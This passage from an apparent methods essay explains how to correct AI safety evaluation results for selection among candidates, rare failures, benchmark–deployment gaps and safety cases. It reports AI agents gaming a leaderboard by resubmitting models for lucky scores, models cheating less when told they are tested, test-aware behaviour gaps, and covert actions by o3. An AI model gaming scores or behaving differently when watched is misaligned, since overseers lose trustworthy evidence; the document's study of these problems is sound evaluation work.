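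1. The developer writes each end of each range in terms of linear pieces. A piece is a fixed linear formula applied to the measured rates. For example, if the unchanged model fails 30% of the time and a judge catches at least 90% of failures, one piece of the lower end is 30 − m/0.9, where m is the percentage of responses that the judge flags. The lower end is the highest of its pieces, and the upper end is the lowest of its pieces.
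2. The developer writes the selection as linear inequalities. Recipe A wins, with judge 2 setting its lower end, when judge 2's piece for A is at least as high as every other lower piece of every recipe. Each comparison is a linear inequality in the flag rates. Together they describe a flat-sided region called a polyhedron, so Han and McCloskey call this polyhedral selection.
3. For the conditional bound, the developer considers only repetitions in which the rates fall in that region. The winning piece then follows a truncated normal distribution, and the earlier calculation gives a lower bound on its true value. The true lower end is the highest of the true pieces, so the bound holds for it too.
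4. For the simultaneous bound, which Han and McCloskey call the projection bound, the developer subtracts a margin large enough to cover the errors in all the lower pieces of all the recipes at once.
5. For the hybrid bound, the developer combines the conditional and simultaneous calculations as before. Han and McCloskey recommend the same split as Andrews and colleagues, with a tenth of the error allowance going to the simultaneous part.

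The upper end works the same way with the directions reversed. A two-sided 95% interval usually allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, and it covers the whole range, not only the true value.

The second step has to condition on which judge sets the lower end. Otherwise, the cases in which A wins form a union of several polyhedra, and the simple truncated-normal calculation no longer applies. Other selection rules need more conditions. The smallest-worst-regret rule, for example, requires conditioning on which piece sets each end of every recipe's range and which rival causes each recipe's worst regret. Each extra condition can make the interval longer.

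The undominated rule needs care because it can leave several recipes. The conditional interval is valid for each recipe among the repetitions in which that recipe survives. Using the same data to pick the most promising survivor is a further selection. The hybrid interval requires a rule that ends with one recipe, and the inequalities must describe that whole rule.

### Schooling and job training

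Han and McCloskey applied the method to 9,223 people eligible for an American job-training programme. Each of the eight possible policies sets whether people get a high-school diploma and then whether they get job training, and the training decision may depend on their earnings in between. The programme offered training at random, but not everyone complied, and diplomas were not assigned at random. The data therefore give only a range for each policy's outcome, the probability of earning more than the median over 30 months.

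The selected policy was the one with the highest estimated lower bound. The table gives 95% intervals for its outcome and their coverage in two simulated designs based on the same setting, each with a sample size of 1,000.

| Interval | Result for the chosen policy | Coverage in design 1 | Coverage in design 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 0.32 to 0.78 | 66% | 88% |
| Conditional | 0.28 to infinity | 94% | 94% |
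| Simultaneous | 0.29 to 0.79 | 99% | 99% |
| Hybrid | 0.28 to 0.73 | 94% | 95% |

The hybrid interval is slightly shorter than the conventional one, so restoring coverage didn't require a longer interval here. The conditional interval has no upper limit, so it adds nothing to the fact that a probability can't exceed 1. But the three corrected lower ends are almost the same, so the choice among them would have made little difference to someone who only had to show a minimum outcome. The conventional lower end is 3 or 4 percentage points higher.

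All four intervals include 0.5. By definition, about half of the people in the data earned more than the median, so the results don't show that the recommended policy would improve on what already happened.

The conventional interval sometimes works. In a simulation with only two options, its coverage was 95% in two of the three designs and 86% in the other. The developer can't tell from the results which case they are in. In the eight-policy simulations, the hybrid interval was 10% to 20% shorter than the simultaneous one in favourable conditions and 5% to 10% longer in unfavourable ones.

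### An illustration for an AI evaluation

Nobody appears to have applied Han and McCloskey's method to an AI intervention yet. They apply it to economic policy, and one of their simulations uses figures from a cholesterol drug trial. The closest precedent is probably *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023), which used Imbens–Manski intervals to evaluate algorithms that assign reviewers to papers. The researchers found a key assumption hard to verify, but a version of the interval with different assumptions gave nearly identical results. These intervals don't correct for choosing the best policy.

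This example uses invented counts to show how Han and McCloskey's method could work for recipes A, B and C. The model modified with each recipe answers a separate set of 2,000 prompts, and two judges grade every answer. The developer knows that the unchanged model's true failure rate is 30% and that neither judge raises false alarms. For any given recipe, both judges have the same minimum sensitivity, but this minimum differs between recipes.

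| Recipe | Flagged by judge 1 | Flagged by judge 2 | Minimum sensitivity | Benefit range from judge 1 | Benefit range from judge 2 | Combined range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 520 | 486 | 90% | 1.1 to 4.0 | 3.0 to 5.7 | 3.0 to 4.0 |
| B | 440 | 420 | 75% | 0.7 to 8.0 | 2.0 to 9.0 | 2.0 to 8.0 |
| C | 360 | 330 | 55% | −2.7 to 12.0 | 0.0 to 13.5 | 0.0 to 12.0 |

1. Before seeing the scores, the developer fixes the list of recipes, the minimum sensitivities, the selection rule and the type of bound. Here the rule is the best worst case.
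2. The developer calculates the six lower ends. The highest is judge 2's figure for A, 3.0 points, so the developer adopts A.
3. The standard error of this figure is that of the flag rate divided by the minimum sensitivity, √(0.243 × 0.757 / 2,000) / 0.9, or 1.07 points.
4. The developer finds the closest competitor among the other five figures. It is judge 2's figure for B, 2.0 points. Judge 1's figure for A also had to be lower than 3.0, but the two judges graded the same answers and mostly agree, so this condition has less effect.
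5. The developer calculates the chosen bound. The simultaneous bound divides the 5% error allowance equally among the six figures, which gives a multiplier of 2.39.

The next table compares the possible results, and adds a case in which each recipe answers 8,000 prompts and the percentages stay the same.

| 95% lower bound on A's benefit, in points | 2,000 prompts per recipe | 8,000 prompts per recipe |
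|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Simultaneous | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| Conditional | −0.6 | 1.9 |
| Hybrid | −0.1 | 1.9 |

With 2,000 prompts, A's lead over B is slightly less than one standard error, and of the three corrected bounds, only the simultaneous one supports the claim that A helps at all. With 8,000 prompts, the lead is nearly two standard errors and the three bounds almost agree. The same pattern holds for close and distant runners-up when each recipe has a single measured benefit.

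More prompts would eventually bring all the bounds close to 3 points, but no further. If people read more of the answers that the judges passed, and this raised judge 2's minimum sensitivity on A from 90% to 93%, the estimated lower end would rise from 3.0 points to 3.9.

The rule for choosing an intervention affects the claim more than the choice of bound does. A developer who took the judges' verdicts at face value would adopt C, which has by far the fewest flagged answers. But the estimated lower end of the range for C's benefit is zero, so even an unlimited number of prompts with the same flag rates would not show that C helps.

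### What the method requires

The conditional and hybrid intervals need a selection rule that the developer can write as linear inequalities. All the rules above qualify. If a committee chooses by unwritten judgement, only the simultaneous interval is valid.

Each range must also have a lower end that is the highest of several linear pieces and an upper end that is the lowest of several. This is true when the assumed limits for several judges all hold, but not when a developer believes that one of two judges is reliable without knowing which. Any benefit consistent with either judge is then possible, so the lower end is the lower of the two judges' lower ends. *Inference on Union Bounds* (Bei, 2023) provides a separate method for such cases.

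The illustration also treated the minimum sensitivities as known. If they are estimated from human grading of a separate sample, the developer can split the error allowance, for example 1% for the sensitivities and 4% for the flag rates. The limits must then hold for all three recipes at once, because any of them could have been chosen.

As with a single measured benefit, the normal approximation is inaccurate for very rare failures, and the estimated standard error is zero if the judges flag none of a recipe's 2,000 answers. Han and McCloskey adapt their method to pieces with no variance by setting the bound equal to the estimate if such a piece is selected. But they justify this only for pieces that are clearly too low to set the lower end, or too high to set the upper end. Here the piece with no variance sets the lower end, so the bound would have no margin for error.

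The exact binomial method avoids this. With the same allowance as each of the six figures above, it gives an upper bound of 0.24% on the flag rate. If the judge catches at least 55% of failures, the true failure rate is at most about 0.4%. Han and McCloskey's simulations provide little evidence about such cases. Those with a sample size of 100 drew the rates from a normal distribution, so they couldn't test the approximation. In those with a sample size of 1,000, every combination of outcomes had a probability of at least about 2%.

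Finally, the method needs a finite list of candidates, fixed in advance. Like the earlier intervals, it fails for an open-ended search on the same prompts, because nobody can write the inequalities for every recipe the search might have produced.

A fresh test of the winner solves the selection problem here too, but two judges would still give two noisy lower ends, and reporting the higher one would again be too optimistic. The developer can avoid this by using the first test to choose the judge as well as the recipe. In the illustration, this means running A on new prompts and using only judge 2's verdicts for the lower bound. The true lower end is at least as high as the one implied by judge 2 alone, so the ordinary margin of 1.645 standard errors is enough. If judge 2 again flagged 486 of 2,000 answers, the bound would be 1.2 points, the same as the conventional bound from the first test,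 but it would now have its stated coverage.

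## From a measured benefit to a safety claim

Even a fresh test measures only how the model behaves with the chosen intervention on prompts like those in the test. A safety claim usually also has to cover failures too rare to appear in the test, the requests real users send, and the harm failures cause. Correcting for selection helps with rare failures, but the rest of the claim requires other evidence.

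### No failures in n prompts

For the most serious harms, a developer hopes to see no failures at all. If the true failure rate is p and the prompts are independent, the chance of getting through n prompts without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance is exactly 5%, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Solving for p gives

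p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is close to 3/n when n is large, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model with no failures on that many prompts has an upper bound of 0.57%, or one in 174. If the judge may miss up to 10% of failures, the bound rises to 0.64%.

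Related prompts weaken the result. Suppose the 520 prompts are 52 requests, each phrased ten ways, and failures on two phrasings of the same request have a correlation of 0.1. The earlier correction for clusters leaves the equivalent of 274 independent prompts, which gives a bound of 1.09%. Kaur warns that this is approximate and suggests a beta-binomial model, in which each request has its own failure rate. That model gives a bound of 0.82% here. A developer who doesn't know the correlation can count each request as a single trial, which gives a bound of 5.6% that holds however similar the phrasings are.

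The count also has to be in the same unit as the claim. Kaur's example is the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. This gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among all 1,640. A reader therefore can't work out how often a user would receive a harmful response.

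### Choosing among clean results

Suppose twenty candidates each fail on 0.5% of prompts. Each has a 7.4% chance of passing 520 prompts without a failure. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.926^20, or about 78%. The developer will usually be able to adopt a candidate with no recorded failures, although it is no safer than the others. If the true rates were all just above 0.57%, at least one candidate would pass every prompt 64% of the time, and the usual upper bound on its failure rate would be below the true rate.

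With the Bonferroni allowance of 0.25% per candidate, the winner's upper bound becomes 1 − 0.0025^(1/520), or 1.15%. Since 0.0025 is 0.05 squared, allowing for twenty candidates exactly doubles the number of prompts needed for any bound. To get back to 0.57%, the developer could run another 520 prompts on each of the twenty candidates, or run 520 fresh prompts on the winner alone.

If several candidates have clean records, the developer may choose among them on other grounds, such as helpfulness. The 1.15% bound still holds because it covers every candidate. But a clean record doesn't reliably identify the safest candidate. If one of the twenty fails 0.05% of the time and the rest fail 0.5% of the time, a developer who picks at random among the clean ones gets the safest candidate only about 43% of the time.

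### How much a clean result can prove

An upper bound doesn't show how far a clean result should change someone's mind. To measure this, Kaur compares two possible failure rates, p and a safer rate, usually half of p. A clean result is more likely under the safer rate. The ratio of the two probabilities is

((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))^n

The new odds of the higher rate are the prior odds multiplied by this ratio. The developer needs about 2 ln(F)/p clean prompts to reduce the odds by a factor of F. Kaur's exact figures, which follow from the formulas, are below.

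| What the clean result should achieve | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the higher rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |
| Have at most a 5% chance of occurring if the rate is p | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |

A few hundred prompts are therefore enough at a 1% failure rate. Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as the most anyone could feasibly run. Below a failure rate of about 1.4 in 100,000, even that many clean prompts can't halve the odds. Kaur concludes that larger benchmarks are the wrong tool for harms this rare and that developers need other kinds of evidence.

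That boundary depends on the standard. It rises to 4.6 in 100,000 if the odds have to fall tenfold, and drops to 0.7 in 100,000 if the safer possibility is a rate near zero. A clean run of 100,000 prompts still gives an upper bound of 3 in 100,000, but it can't distinguish a rate of 1 in 100,000 from half that. Kaur derives the standard from how bad each error would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds start even, the odds have to fall a hundredfold.

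In one of Kaur's headline results, a clean run of 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with a single failure when the higher rate is 1%. This is easy to misread, because both outcomes favour the safer rate. The higher rate would produce about five failures, so even a single failure is evidence against it. The two outcomes favour different rates, with the clean run being the stronger evidence, only when the higher rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

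Kaur's analysis doesn't cover selection, which can remove almost all of the evidence a clean test provides. Suppose all twenty candidates share the same failure rate, either 1% or 0.5%, and the developer reports only that one of them passed 138 prompts without a failure. If that candidate had been chosen in advance, the result would halve the odds of the higher rate. But with twenty candidates, the chance that at least one passes is 99.7% even at the 1% rate, so the report barely changes the odds.

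Skilled attackers can provide much more evidence per trial. In Kaur's illustration, a red team (people who try to make the model misbehave) succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign by this team provides about as much evidence as 4,400 clean prompts at a rate of 0.1%. If the team also succeeded against 85% of safe models, five failed campaigns would provide less evidence than that single one, so the success rate against safe models matters too. A hundred attempts that each build on the last count as one trial.

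### When real use differs from the test

All these calculations assume that real requests resemble the test prompts. Kaur points out that without some assumption connecting the two, a test with no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use, because the failures could be concentrated in requests that users often send but the test rarely includes. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the queries. This shows that the benchmarks differ from ordinary use, but they might still resemble real attacks.

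In the running example, the failure rate falls from 30% to 22% on the test. Suppose a fifth of real requests are of a kind that the test doesn't cover. The other four-fifths contribute 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 points to the overall benefit. If the unchanged model also fails on 30% of the uncovered requests, the winner's benefit on them could range from −70 points (if it always fails) to 30 points (if it never fails). The overall benefit is then between 6.4 − 0.2 × 70 = −7.6 points and 6.4 + 0.2 × 30 = 12.4 points. More test prompts of the kind already covered would not narrow this range.

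The table shows how further assumptions about the new requests narrow it. The last column replaces the measured 8 points with the simultaneous lower bound of 2.4.

| Assumption about the new fifth of requests | Overall benefit if the test result is exact | Lower bound after correcting for selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | −13.6 to 26.4 | −18.1 |
| The unchanged model fails 30% of the time | −7.6 to 12.4 | −12.1 |
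| Also, the winner fails at most twice as often as on the test | 3.6 to 12.4 | −3.1 |
| Or, the winner's failure rate is within 10 points of its test rate | 6.0 to 10.0 | 0.4 |
| Or, the winner is no worse than the unchanged model | 6.4 to 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Or, the benefit is the same as on the test | 8.0 | 2.4 |

The winner may be worse than the unchanged model, even though safety training is meant to help. An intervention can teach a model to refuse familiar wording without making it safer in general. Kaur suggests testing for this by rewriting prompts in the past tense, in other languages or as role play, and by holding back whole families of attacks.

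If the developer can collect some of the new requests, measuring how the winner performs on them is better than assuming it. Suppose the winner fails on 60 of 200 of them, the same rate as the unchanged model. The overall benefit is then 6.4 points. Because these requests make up a fifth of use, the noise in the new measurement is also weighted by a fifth. The overall standard error is 1.7 points, slightly below the original 2.

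Some evidence suggests that gains on tests can carry over to deployment. OpenAI built tests from failures it had observed while a long-running agent was in use, and found that doing better on them led to safer behaviour after deployment. This supports building tests from real failures, but it doesn't show how much of a gain on an ordinary benchmark would carry over.

### Predicting an agent in a new setting

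More detailed observation can't fully close this gap. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines what an observer can infer about an agent that picks the action it expects to work best. The observer sees the agent's decisions and their results in one environment. The agent correctly predicts the effects of its actions there, but the observer can't see the internal model that produces those predictions.

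The paper's example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure also affects the outcome. A second drug then fixes every patient's blood pressure at one value. Among the original patients, 40% had that value naturally, and treatment 1 worked for all of them while treatment 0 worked for half. This group contributes 20 percentage points to treatment 1's advantage across the whole population. For the other 60%, nobody has seen how well either treatment works once the drug changes their blood pressure. The AI could therefore expect treatment 1 to be anywhere from 40 points worse to 80 points better overall, and the observer can't tell which treatment it will choose. The arithmetic is the same as for the untested fifth of requests.

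Bellot and colleagues prove that if some part of the environment changes in an unknown way, the AI's past behaviour isn't enough to rule out any decision. Data from several environments narrow the bounds on what the AI will do, and data on the new patients can too. But even if the observer knows that 90% of the new patients have the relevant blood pressure, up from 40%, the bounds don't rule out either treatment. The bounds widen if the AI's predictions are only roughly right or if it pursues a goal that is only correlated with the intended one.

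These worst-case results for an idealised agent show that a long record of good behaviour does not by itself guarantee good behaviour after an unspecified change. The guarantee has to come from knowledge of what changed, tests under the new conditions, or evidence about how the model works internally. The results don't imply that language models usually behave unpredictably.

### When the model recognises a test

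A test can differ from real use because the model can tell it is a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal states of all six models it studied distinguished test prompts from deployment prompts. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

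Models may behave better when they know they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task, saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut the rate at which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated from 34% to 7%, but the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. The newer model's measured advantage is therefore 23 points without the line and 46 with it. The experiment used a single task designed to tempt the model, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

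Models can also behave worse in a test than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how well six models, acting as agents, respected warnings in an OpenAI test and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse on the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test runs and in 5% to 24% of real ones.

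The agents' results depended on what they thought the test was for. According to Infobae, agents succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but 23% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen found that telling agents they were in a test made no significant difference, while naming the right or wrong purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The test matched real cases only approximately, but *OpenAI's How we measure alignment* notes that models with better test scores tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for comparing them.

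If recognition changes the failure rate by the same amount before and after the intervention, the measured benefit is unaffected. But for the two of the six models whose gaps between testing and real use differ most, the difference in test scores would misstate the difference in real use by 27 points. A model and its fine-tuned version probably have more similar gaps than that, although the intervention may change how the model responds to tests. OpenAI raised this possibility in *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), after training had cut the rate of covert actions by its o3 model from 13% to 0.4%.

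The model's ability to recognise tests could account for nearly all of the benefit in the running example. Suppose the winner fails on 14% of the prompts it classifies as tests and 30% of the rest. If it classifies half of the test prompts as tests, its measured failure rate is 22%. If it classifies only 5% of real requests as tests, its failure rate in use is 29.2%. Compared with an unchanged model that fails 30% of the time in both settings, the benefit is 8 percentage points in the evaluation but only 0.8 in use. Picking the best of twenty scores also favours recipes that make the model better at recognising tests or make its behaviour change more when it recognises one.

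Developers now report how often models recognise tests more readily than they report how this recognition affects behaviour. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic found signs that recognition shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. It had measured such an effect for an earlier model. In a system card passage quoted by Ivanov, Anthropic reports that suppressing an internal representation of being tested moderately increased misaligned behaviour.

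The effect can go either way, so a developer can't correct for it by subtracting a standard allowance. Running both models with and without a stated test purpose would show whether the benefit depends on stating that purpose. OpenAI also has models continue real conversations from which it has removed identifying details, though inconsistent answers from a simulated tool can reveal that the setting is artificial. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

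### How an estimate enters a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks the overall claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage of development or release. Evaluations are the main evidence for safety cases across the industry, according to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models recognise tests.

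*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) works through a hypothetical case in which a developer wants to show that an AI assistant does not increase the expected harm from inexperienced attackers by more than a threshold T. The argument converts a test result into an amount of harm in four steps.

1. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and a red team tries to get the assistant to fulfil them. The developer records how much time each tester needs.
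2. The developer adds the time that attackers would lose when the company bans their accounts.
3. A model of misuse converts the extra time into a lower chance of success. If getting past the safeguards takes an extra 50 hours, an attacker who has spent 150 hours is only as likely to succeed as one who has spent 100 hours with an unprotected assistant.
4. The developer averages the chance of success over the time that attackers are willing to spend, then multiplies it by the number of attempts per year and the damage per success. Subtracting the same figure for a world without the assistant gives the added harm.

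The paper's formula for the world without the assistant uses the success curve for an unprotected assistant. This must be a misprint, since the paper defines a separate curve for the world without the assistant.

The developer's 8-point benefit would make very little difference in such a model. Suppose an attacker can retry a refused request, each try takes a minute, and the tries are independent. Getting answers to 100 requests takes about 5.6 hours at a 30% failure rate and 7.6 hours at 22%. The intervention adds about two hours to an attempt that, by the paper's definition, lasts more than two weeks.

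A low failure rate matters more. With an upper bound of 0.57%, the same 100 requests take at least 290 hours. Correcting for selection among twenty candidates raises the bound to 1.15% and halves the minimum delay the developer can claim, to 145 hours. A real attacker might also find one trick that works on every request, so the safety case relies on a red team rather than a fixed list of prompts.

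The other inputs are much less certain. Suppose attackers make ten attempts a year, the assistant raises their chance of success from 1% to 1.5%, and each success causes $1 billion of damage. The added harm is $50 million a year. If the number of attempts and the damage per success could each be three times as large or a third as large, the range is about $6 million to $450 million, and a better refusal test would not narrow it.

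Clymer and colleagues call their approach a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They list six assumptions, including that attempts are independent and that the assistant affects risk only by saving attackers time. They say some are false but that a developer can make all of them cautious. They also don't rely on the first estimate alone. In their simulation, a trick that defeats all the safeguards takes three months to push the risk above the threshold, so a developer who corrects problems within one month would act in time.

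The weakest part now is probably the claim that the assistant behaves the same way in testing as in use. The paper argues that dramatic differences could come only from rare misalignment, data poisoning or a model faking good behaviour, and it considers all three implausible in this setting. Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that a model can also behave differently because it misjudges what a test is for, without having any hidden goal.

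### Safer than before, or safe enough

A lower bound on the benefit supports the relative claim that the model is safer than it was, but a safety case like the one from Clymer and colleagues needs the absolute claim that the remaining risk is below a threshold. In the running example, the simultaneous bound supports a benefit of at least 2.4 points on the test, but the failure rate could still be 27.6%. The model may therefore comply with more than a quarter of the requests it should refuse.

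Harm can also increase despite a relative improvement. If the failure rate falls from 30% to 22% while the number of harmful requests doubles, the number of failures rises by 47%. A more capable model may do more damage each time it fails. In the misuse model, the threshold applies to the harm added compared with having no assistant, so the unchanged assistant is the wrong baseline.

For rare failures, the absolute claim that the rate is low can be easier to support than the claim that an intervention lowered it. A developer who sees no failures in 299 prompts can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. Kaur calculates that a developer would need about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%.

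A relative claim can sometimes hold even when the numbers behind it change. Qin and Tong (2026), in *What Does an Evaluation License?*, rescored the results of AgentDojo, a test of attacks on AI agents, in five ways. Claude 3.5's attack success rate ranged from 1.1% to 3.8%, but it was the lowest of the three models under every method. The order of the other two models reversed under two of the five methods. Similarly, an evaluation may support the claim that a system is safer than before without supporting the claim that it is safer by at least 4.5 points.

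### Discipline or false precision?

A developer who reports a bound has to state what the result can support. "At most 0.57% on prompts like these" shows how strong the evidence is, whereas "we observed no harmful outputs" could describe 50 prompts or 50,000. The developer can also calculate in advance what a test with no failures would show, and change the test if that isn't enough. In a preliminary review of nine public reports on leading models, Kaur found only one result that gave both the exact number of failures and the exact number of trials. In a safety case, the developer can also state each remaining assumption, so that critics can challenge the weak ones directly.

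The objection is that the 95% covers only random error and selection, not the chance that users differ from the test or that the model recognises it. Suppose a reader is 80% confident in the assumption that connects the test to real use. The 5% and 20% chances of error can add up, so the argument supports only 75% confidence in the final claim. Few readers will make that adjustment once the bound appears in a summary as "95% confidence". The misuse model can make this worse by combining several guesses into a single dollar figure.

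Making every guess cautious isn't a complete answer, because overly conservative evaluations can "cry wolf" and burden companies for no reason, as Clymer and colleagues warn. They still consider an uncertain model generally more helpful than none, but they urge caution when a safety case is highly sensitive to the model's details. An uncertain model is probably most useful for comparing safeguards or finding the weakest assumption. It is a poor basis for a release that depends on an estimate of $50 million being below a threshold of $60 million.

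The objection is also weaker when a bound counts against a claim. In the running example, the corrected bound on the test is 2.4 points, below the required 4.5, so the evidence is insufficient even before considering real users. A bound of 5 points would meet the requirement on the test, but the developer would still have to defend every assumption needed to apply that result to real use.

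## Writing the report, and checking a published one

A report on a chosen intervention needs eight items, most of which take only a sentence.

1. The target, meaning whether the figure describes one trained model, the recipe that produced it or the whole search, and what kind of requests it covers.
2. The number of attempts, including reruns, scored checkpoints and abandoned recipes.
3. The selection rule, including any minimum standard that candidates had to meet, and whether the developer fixed it before seeing the scores.
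4. Which data chose the winner, which data measured it, and how often the developer had already used the second set.
5. The sources of noise that the standard error includes, and those it leaves out.
6. The naive figure and the corrected one, with the method of correction and the runner-up's score.
7. The assumptions behind any bounds, and how wrong they would have to be to change the conclusion.
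8. Any claim that readers might infer but the evidence doesn't support.

Readers can use the naive figure and the runner-up's score to apply a different correction. The individual results are even more useful. Qin and Tong tried to reconstruct past claims from 124 evaluations in Inspect Evals, a public collection of AI tests, and could do so for only 14. The code for running a test was often available, but the original results were not. In the largest part of their review, which stopped at 103 evaluations, the most common obstacles were evidence that they couldn't tie to the claim (47 cases), missing results for the systems compared (35) and missing judge verdicts (9). They recommend releasing the judge's version and settings, its verdict on each response, the rule for missing results and proof that the analysis choices came before the outcomes. In the running example, the verdicts would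 fit in a file of 8,600 rows.

### A model paragraph

A typical announcement of the running example would be: "Our new fine-tuning recipe cuts compliance with harmful requests from 30% to 22%." A report that covers all eight items could replace it with this:

> We trained one model with each of twenty fine-tuning recipes and scored each model on its own sample of 430 harmful requests. We adopted the model that complied least often, as we had planned. It complied with 22% of requests and the runner-up with 23%, compared with 30% for the original model. The measured benefit of 8 percentage points is probably too high, because we chose the best of twenty and measured it on the same requests. Our earlier recipes helped by 2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2, which suggests that the true benefit is about 5 points. With 95% confidence, the benefit is at least 2.4 points (a simultaneous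 bound, chosen in advance). The bound allows for the choice of requests, random decoding and inconsistent judging, but not for differences between training runs. It assumes that the judge raises no false alarms and catches the same share of both models' failures. If the judge catches 90% of the original model's failures but less than 83% of the new model's, the bound no longer shows a benefit. We do not claim that this recipe is the best of the twenty, that its benefit reaches the 4.5 points our safety case requires, or that it would help as much on other kinds of request.

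The 83% comes from dividing 27.6%, the highest share of flagged responses that the simultaneous bound allows, by 33.3%, the original model's true failure rate in the earlier judge-error example.

People who quote a result rarely copy a whole paragraph, so the developer should also write a short version, such as "an estimated 5 points, and at least 2.4 with 95% confidence after allowing for the choice among twenty recipes". A fresh test makes both versions simpler, because the developer can leave out the prior and the correction. With the fresh result from the earlier example, the developer can report 5 points with a lower bound of 2.7.

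### A study of automated safety researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which Anthropic published in August 2026, is a good test of the list because it discloses a lot about a large-scale search. Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked whether AI agents could find training methods that make models safer. (This is not the Chen who studied panels of judges.) They chose ten failures, including deception, compliance with disguised harmful requests (jailbreaks) and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs), and paired each with a small open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters.

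For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes and submitted it to a separate evaluator, which scored it on three to five benchmarks averaging about 200 test examples each. A shared leaderboard and forum let the agents build on one another's results, and together they proposed 1,601 methods.

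The score on each benchmark is the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closes:

(score − untrained model's score) / (1 − untrained model's score)

The leaderboard ranks methods by the geometric mean of these shares, so a method scores zero if there is just one benchmark on which it fails to improve. The winning methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking.

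The study makes claims about training methods, but each leaderboard score measures one trained model, so part of a winner's lead may come from a lucky training run. The researchers also used the chosen methods to train larger models, which is some evidence that the methods work more than once.

### Counting the attempts and the reruns

The number of attempts ranged from 44 for reward hacking to about 220 for sycophancy. The study's plots of scores show 1,660 methods in total, while its breakdown by training technique shows 1,601. This difference hardly matters for selection, because even for power seeking, where it is largest (162 methods versus 125), it changes the expected luck in the best method's score by less than a tenth of a standard error.

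A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 of these cases, the agent had submitted the same model again, hoping for a higher score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became the reported method.

These reruns added little to the bias, since 26 extra attempts are few among 1,601. A rerun on the same questions also changes only the decoding and the judging, so its score varies less by chance than a score on new questions would. The agents' rules treated picking the best of several reruns as cheating, but the leaderboard winner was itself the best of about 150 noisy scores, which inflates the winning score in the same way. An agent that changed one minor setting and resubmitted would have had nearly the same chance of a lucky score as one that reran its method, without breaking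 the rule.

Each rerun also gives a pair of scores for one model, and 26 pairs would be enough for a fair estimate of the noise from decoding and judging.

### The capability check

A method could win only if it passed a check on general ability. The check used 300 questions on academic subjects (MMLU), 200 school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and 200 instruction-following tests (IFEval). A method failed if the trained model's 95% interval on any of the three lay entirely below the untrained model's.

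This rule misses most drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. All ten reported methods scored lower on IFEval, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. If the methods had no effect on instruction-following, all ten scores would fall about one time in a thousand. The method for reward hacking also lost 10 points on GSM8K. The researchers write that the check "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged". These results contradict Anthropic's public summary, which says that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities".

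The check could have detected smaller drops with the same number of questions. Two intervals of equal width stop overlapping only when the scores are 1.4 times as far apart as an ordinary significance test requires. That test would have detected drops of about 8 to 9 points, and comparing the two models question by question would probably have detected even smaller ones.

Selection probably also makes the chosen methods' measured drops in ability somewhat smaller than their true drops. A method whose true drop is right at the threshold passes about half the time, and it passes when noise raises its ability scores.

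### Three sets of data

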